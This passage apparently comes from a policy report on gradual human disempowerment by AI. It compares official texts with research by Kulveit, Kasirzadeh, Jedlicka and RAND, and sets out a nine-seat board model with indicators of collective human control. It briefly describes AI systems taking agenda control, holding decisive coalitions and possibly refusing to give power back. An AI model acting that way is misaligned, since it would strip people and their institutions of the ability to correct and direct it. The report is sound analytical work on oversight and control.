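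The Consensus seems to recognise part of this problem. It calls for the new institutions to deal with AI competition that is "misaligned with the public good", as well as with agents that break legal or social norms. This could cover a market in which every agent behaves properly and people still lose out. A legislature might then require human participation in some decisions, or give the public a say in which services companies may automate. The Consensus does not propose such measures, and it expresses doubt that existing institutions will change quickly enough to adopt even those it does propose.

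It excludes policy research, which helps explain why the remedy goes no further, though it accepts that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without robust policies. This division of labour is reasonable for most technical risks, since engineers can improve a safeguard and leave lawmakers to require it. It suits gradual disempowerment less well, because most of what might prevent disempowerment is a matter of law, taxation and political organisation.

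The summary for policymakers omits both passages on gradual disempowerment. Under loss of control, it lists model evaluations, limits on dangerous capabilities, and checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Under AI agents in the economy, it treats doubts about reliability and security as obstacles to adoption that research can help remove. Companies and customers have good reason to want more reliable agents, but wider adoption is also how gradual disempowerment would come about. An official who read only the summary would not learn this.

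### Scores on the five elements

"Partly" means the same as in the earlier tables. The UN report has several rows because its chapters deal with different kinds of lost influence.

| Part of the text | Collective loss | Displaced participation | Systems reinforce one another | Irreversible loss | Aligning single systems is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN report: countries and the economy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
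| UN report: democracy and information | Largely | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| UN report: agents, oversight and capacity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Singapore 2026: gradual loss of control (1.4) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Largely | Partly |
| Singapore 2026: institutions for agents (4.3) | Yes | Largely | Partly | No | Largely |

The UN report overlaps with the paper's argument in many places, but its chapters stand alone. A reader would have to connect the tax question in one chapter with the discussion of democracy in another to see that a state might stop needing its voters' money while those voters lose the ability to agree on what it is doing.

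The Singapore Consensus has adopted the concept of gradual disempowerment. Both passages name it and rely on Kulveit and colleagues for its central claim, so they make little sense without the paper's argument. Neither sets out all five elements, and their partial scores reflect how much of that argument readers must look up.

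## The dispute over whether the official wording lost the claim

Official texts have split the argument of Kulveit and colleagues among human autonomy, loss of control, labour markets and societal resilience. A critic can call this a loss because the argument depends on the links between those subjects, while a defender can call it sensible because officials have to write about things they can observe and regulate. Hardly anyone has debated the question directly, though several researchers have published views on closely related ones. Unattributed arguments below are this report's own analysis.

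### Individual remedies and competitive pressure

Suppose two insurers each employ 100 people to assess claims, and train them so well in AI literacy that they pass every reliance drill. One insurer then finds that AI can handle nine in ten claims as well as people can, so it keeps ten assessors and cuts its premiums. The other has to do the same or lose its customers, so it no longer needs much of its assessors' judgement, even though that judgement is excellent.

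States can face the same pressure. An army can train its officers to know exactly when to distrust an AI system, and still replace them if a rival's systems react faster than any officer could. AI literacy and reliance drills improve human judgement, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about the demand for that judgement, which depends on what competitors do. A text that recommends only measures for individuals therefore does not address the main cause of gradual disempowerment.

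In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related complaint about AI policy in general, which is that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh calls this a "risk fragmentation problem". The bias towards individuals is older than AI policy. *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic*, a chapter on measuring development, criticises existing indicators of agency for putting too much weight on individuals' ability to make choices. It proposes measuring whether a population can imagine things together, organise around shared goals and achieve them.

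Ordinary administrative language can express more of the claim than most official texts do. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, raised concerns about "full or partial displacement of human decision making and discretion" in its *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A draft ACUS report on regulatory enforcement (2024) went further, urging agencies to look beyond "narrow, risk-based analysis" and consider what they may be giving up as they rely more on AI, including their expertise and human character. Both texts cover only government agencies, not the economy or culture, but they show that officials could write about institutions losing their human staff without the vocabulary of existential risk.

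### What the official wording has in its favour

A hospital can find out within weeks whether its doctors correct wrong AI recommendations, and a regulator can order the hospital to train them. Nobody can yet measure humanity's influence over its institutions, and the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 called effects on that scale "highly speculative". It is also hard to assign legal responsibility for a loss that no single company causes.

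The concept itself needs a clearer definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for the limited case of military AI. If a legislature put the phrase into a statute today, courts would have to decide how much influence people must lose, over what, and for how long.

Officials also need support from people who disagree about the future. A health minister who thinks gradual disempowerment will never happen can still vote for rules against automation bias. If the same rules opened with a statement that humanity might permanently lose control of its institutions, she might oppose them, and patients would have less protection.

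Terms applied to individuals can also support conclusions about society. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) derives society's control of AI from the familiar requirement of human agency and oversight. It treats a deployed AI system as a way of combining many people's preferences into one decision, then evaluates whether that method is fair. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines "control" as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. It describes the loss of this capacity as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational, and connects this account to the work of Kulveit and colleagues. A future official text could therefore keep the established terms and widen their definitions.

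In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model one way in which individual reliance on AI could harm everyone. They assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A farmer who gets the right answer from an AI system learns less that she can pass on to her neighbours than one who works out for herself why her crop failed. Each farmer gains from the advice, but the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can make people better off overall, but the harm outweighs the benefit when AI is very accurate. There can also be a tipping point, because general knowledge lasts only if people keep working to sustain it.

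This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result is theoretical. The result supports the official interest in how individuals use AI, but the term "overreliance" fits it poorly, because in the model the most reliable systems do the most damage. Teaching the farmers to spot AI errors would not reduce that damage.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for "situational disempowerment", which includes distorted perceptions of reality and value judgements that are not really the user's own. It suggests that competition could spread the problem, because if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, more and more important work will depart from those values. The study acknowledges that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues is more permanent, structural and pervasive than situational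 disempowerment.

The official wording is easiest to defend in rules about a particular product, such as a diagnostic tool, because a hospital using it needs to know exactly what to do. It is harder to defend in reports that survey risks to society. These reports can describe a disputed scenario without endorsing it, as they already do with AI systems that resist human control.

### Kasirzadeh's route from many harms to a collective one

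Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect the subjects that official texts keep apart. She contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

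In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system with the wrong goal spreads its influence through every important part of society. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local problems across the economy, politics and the military, and these problems then interact. For example, disinformation lowers trust in government, which makes it harder for the government to manage a financial crisis. As damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disruption does more harm than the last.

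Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is widespread, and household devices have given criminals new ways to attack infrastructure. Society has survived all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people are too divided by years of disinformation to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

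Unlike gradual disempowerment, her scenario depends on a triggering event, such as a blackout or crash. A society that could restore its power supply quickly might stop it.

The February 2026 report narrowed her argument as well as theirs. It cited her only for losses of individual autonomy that add up across society, though the disruptions she describes include attacks on power grids, unstable markets and mass unemployment.

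Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. She also argues that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but does not estimate the probability of either.

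Her policy proposal is more useful to officials than the scenario. She recommends central oversight of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. The labour ministry could keep its employment statistics and the health regulator its studies of automation bias, if someone were assigned to look for connections between them. This would keep the established terms and still address part of what the critic says those terms lost.

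### Social responses the gradual accounts may be missing

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes both Kasirzadeh's gradual account and that of Kulveit and colleagues in his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* His main objection is that they use only positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next more likely, and leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows it down. He thinks this makes society look passive, and he identifies several social processes that could redirect events.

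People act on what they believe about AI as well as on what AI does. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could lead to restrictions long before AI is able to take those jobs. Jedlička calls a sufficiently powerful response of this kind a "social singularity", meaning a sharp break in society that the expectation of advanced AI causes before the technology arrives.

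Beliefs can also lead to organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička expects that AI could produce opposing blocs: people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or autonomy.

Countries have different institutions, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. The EU has stronger worker protections and social security than the United States, and China's government controls the economy more tightly. Jedlička also points to early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as an 1846 British law that settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Choices about training data or open access could similarly shape AI for decades.

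People can become attached to AI companions and defend them. But they may also resist AI, because people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance.

Some of these processes could speed up gradual disempowerment. Early choices that are hard to reverse might lock in dependence on AI, and companies, workers and users with a stake in AI could block attempts to reduce that dependence. Jedlička recognises that the industry's supporters could make dependence seem normal. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some paths might end in disempowerment. He presents his framework as a way to widen the range of plausible futures and does not claim to predict which will happen.

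Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply by early October 2026, but their existing work answers part of the objection. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she lists as an open question how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She did not build such feedback into her scenario, so the criticism of the scenario still applies. Kulveit and colleagues consider remedies such as redistribution and democratic pressure, and argue that these weaken as institutions stop needing people.

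The disagreement with Jedlička is largely about timing, as the screenwriters' strike shows. Studios had a reason to negotiate because they still needed writers, but the same strike twenty years later might cost them nothing. Resistance has a good chance of changing the outcome if it begins while employers and governments depend on people. Neither side can settle the question of timing with current evidence.

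The critique gives officials another reason not to adopt a single forecast. But it doesn't justify the existing wording, which mostly presents people as users, patients and employees who need protection. If organised resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment, official texts should also address people's ability to strike, campaign and vote for change.

### RAND's model of collective human agency

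In April 2026, RAND's Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux offered a way to measure collective influence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* applies "human agency" to groups and draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

The RAND model differs from earlier formal work such as *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), which simulated one person choosing between actions while an AI system nudged them towards the option it rated best. The paper proposed that AI systems should estimate the effect on the person's future agency and avoid choices that reduce it. The RAND model can describe a loss this approach would miss, because a person may keep all their own options and still lose their say in what a group does.

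In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive over a choice if its members can settle that choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to be decisive. In a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measurements: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They identify three mechanisms that could change these:

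- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people have a role in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and so change who is in the decisive groups.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to track how close they are to it. In the interview that Homeland Security News Wire republished, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. AI systems would be in control and would have to agree to give power back. People might have lost the necessary skills. And removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

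These reasons come from outside the mathematics, which can show where power lies but not whether anyone could win it back. The approach also assumes that an observer can list the members of a deciding group, tell which of them are human and state the rule that turns their preferences into a decision. This is easy for a court or a company board but much harder for a labour market or a culture, where millions of people influence the result and nobody counts votes. The model is therefore best suited to the state and individual organisations, which are only part of what Kulveit and colleagues discuss. It offers a way to measure erosion but no evidence of how much has occurred.

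### A board with nine seats

A hypothetical city planning board has nine seats and needs five votes to approve anything. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. At first all nine members are human. The city then replaces human members with AI systems, one at a time.

| Human seats | AI seats | Minimal coalitions made up only of humans | Minimal coalitions made up only of AI |
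|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 126 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The humans lose the power to decide alone when the fifth AI system takes its seat. They also lose the power to block proposals then, because blocking takes five members too. The warning comes much earlier, after only three replacements, when humans still hold two-thirds of the seats but fewer than 5% of the minimal coalitions are entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux hope to detect this kind of accelerating change.

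The table treats each AI system as an independent member. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models from a few companies may make decisions that millions of people used to make. If the four AI members in the fifth row all ran on the same model, they would probably vote together. They would then need only one human vote to win, while the humans could outvote them only if all five agreed.

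Disenfranchisement, by contrast, would occur if the city cut the board to three human members because AI now does most of the preparatory work, and let any two of them approve a plan. Every coalition able to approve a plan would still be entirely human, but the smallest would have two members instead of five, and six people would have lost their vote.

Agenda control could happen on the original board of nine human members. The board has to choose a site for a bus depot, and the city's software cuts twelve sites to a shortlist of three. The software gives great weight to the price of land, so it leaves out a more expensive site near a railway station. Seven members would have preferred that site, and five votes would have approved it, but they did not know it was available. The board chooses from the shortlist by six votes to three. All 126 minimal coalitions are still human, so a count of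 the membership would show no change.

The formal description of the end state would also fit a case that involves no AI. If a board of nine people could act only unanimously, its full membership would be the only minimal coalition for every choice. Officials would therefore have to check who belongs to the remaining coalition as well as whether there is only one.

### Indicators that officials could use

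Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. They suggest that bodies such as NIST could treat the composition of decisive coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk. RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. None of these researchers' proposals is an official commitment.

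The proposals have already changed in retelling. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in the Christian advocacy outlet The Washington Stand, claims that RAND recommends enforceable minimum thresholds set by NIST. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements, and they mention NIST only in connection with measurement.

"Decisive coalition" is too technical for most official texts, but the idea can be put as a plain question. Can people still make this decision if the AI systems disagree? An official could ask a planning board, a central bank or a court this question every year.

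| Indicator | Data officials would need | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of decisive coalitions | Who votes, the voting rule and which model each AI member uses | Human members who approve everything |
| Size of minimal coalitions | How many people had to agree before and after the organisation adopted AI | An unchanged board that now decides fewer cases |
| Control of the agenda | All the options considered, which ones AI removed and why | Complete records that nobody reads |
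| Capacity to restore human decisions | Timed trials without AI, numbers of trained staff and the legal power to remove AI | A trial that uses only easy cases |

Most governments do not have this information in one place. They would need a register of important decisions, records from before each organisation adopted AI, and comparable data from many organisations over several years. Besides overrides, Boudreaux would track how much time people have to decide and how many tasks a system controls. The agenda data would be the hardest to collect, because software may discard an option without recording it. A regulator could instead ask independent experts to list the options for a sample of decisions, and compare their list with the options the board saw.

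A board's composition and its capacity to restore human decisions are separate measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents people's current agency as a number from 0 to 1, and separately estimates the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful agency under given conditions. A board that lent five seats to AI for a one-year trial would have little human control during that year, but might restore it easily. A board with five human members might seem safer but have no staff left who could prepare a case without AI.

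Restoring human decisions also depends on who can change the rules. If removing an AI member from the planning board takes five of the board's votes, four humans can't do it, however skilled they are. But if the elected city council can remove AI members itself, the public still has a way to take back control. An official measure of restoration should therefore include the bodies that appoint and supervise the decision-makers.

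Counting AI members as lost human influence can be wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical AI that helps citizens vote on hundreds of ballot measures they have no time to study. If the AI followed their wishes, it could increase their influence. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders avoid human checks and balances. If five AI members all obeyed the mayor, the mayor would gain power over other people. Officials would need to know who instructs each system as well as how many seats AI holds.

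A test of whether an institution can restore human decisions is probably the easiest of the available proposals to adopt, because governments already run continuity exercises. Membership thresholds are more direct but easier to satisfy on paper, and neither proposal would remove the pressure to replace people. A national law could at least bind all domestic competitors equally. Binding states equally is much harder, since no army will readily keep slower human decisions if it believes a rival has given them up. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), another RAND publication, connects preserving agency with having enough stability among competing actors to make it possible. A threshold for military decisions would therefore require a way to verify what other states were doing, which is the information officials are least likely to get.
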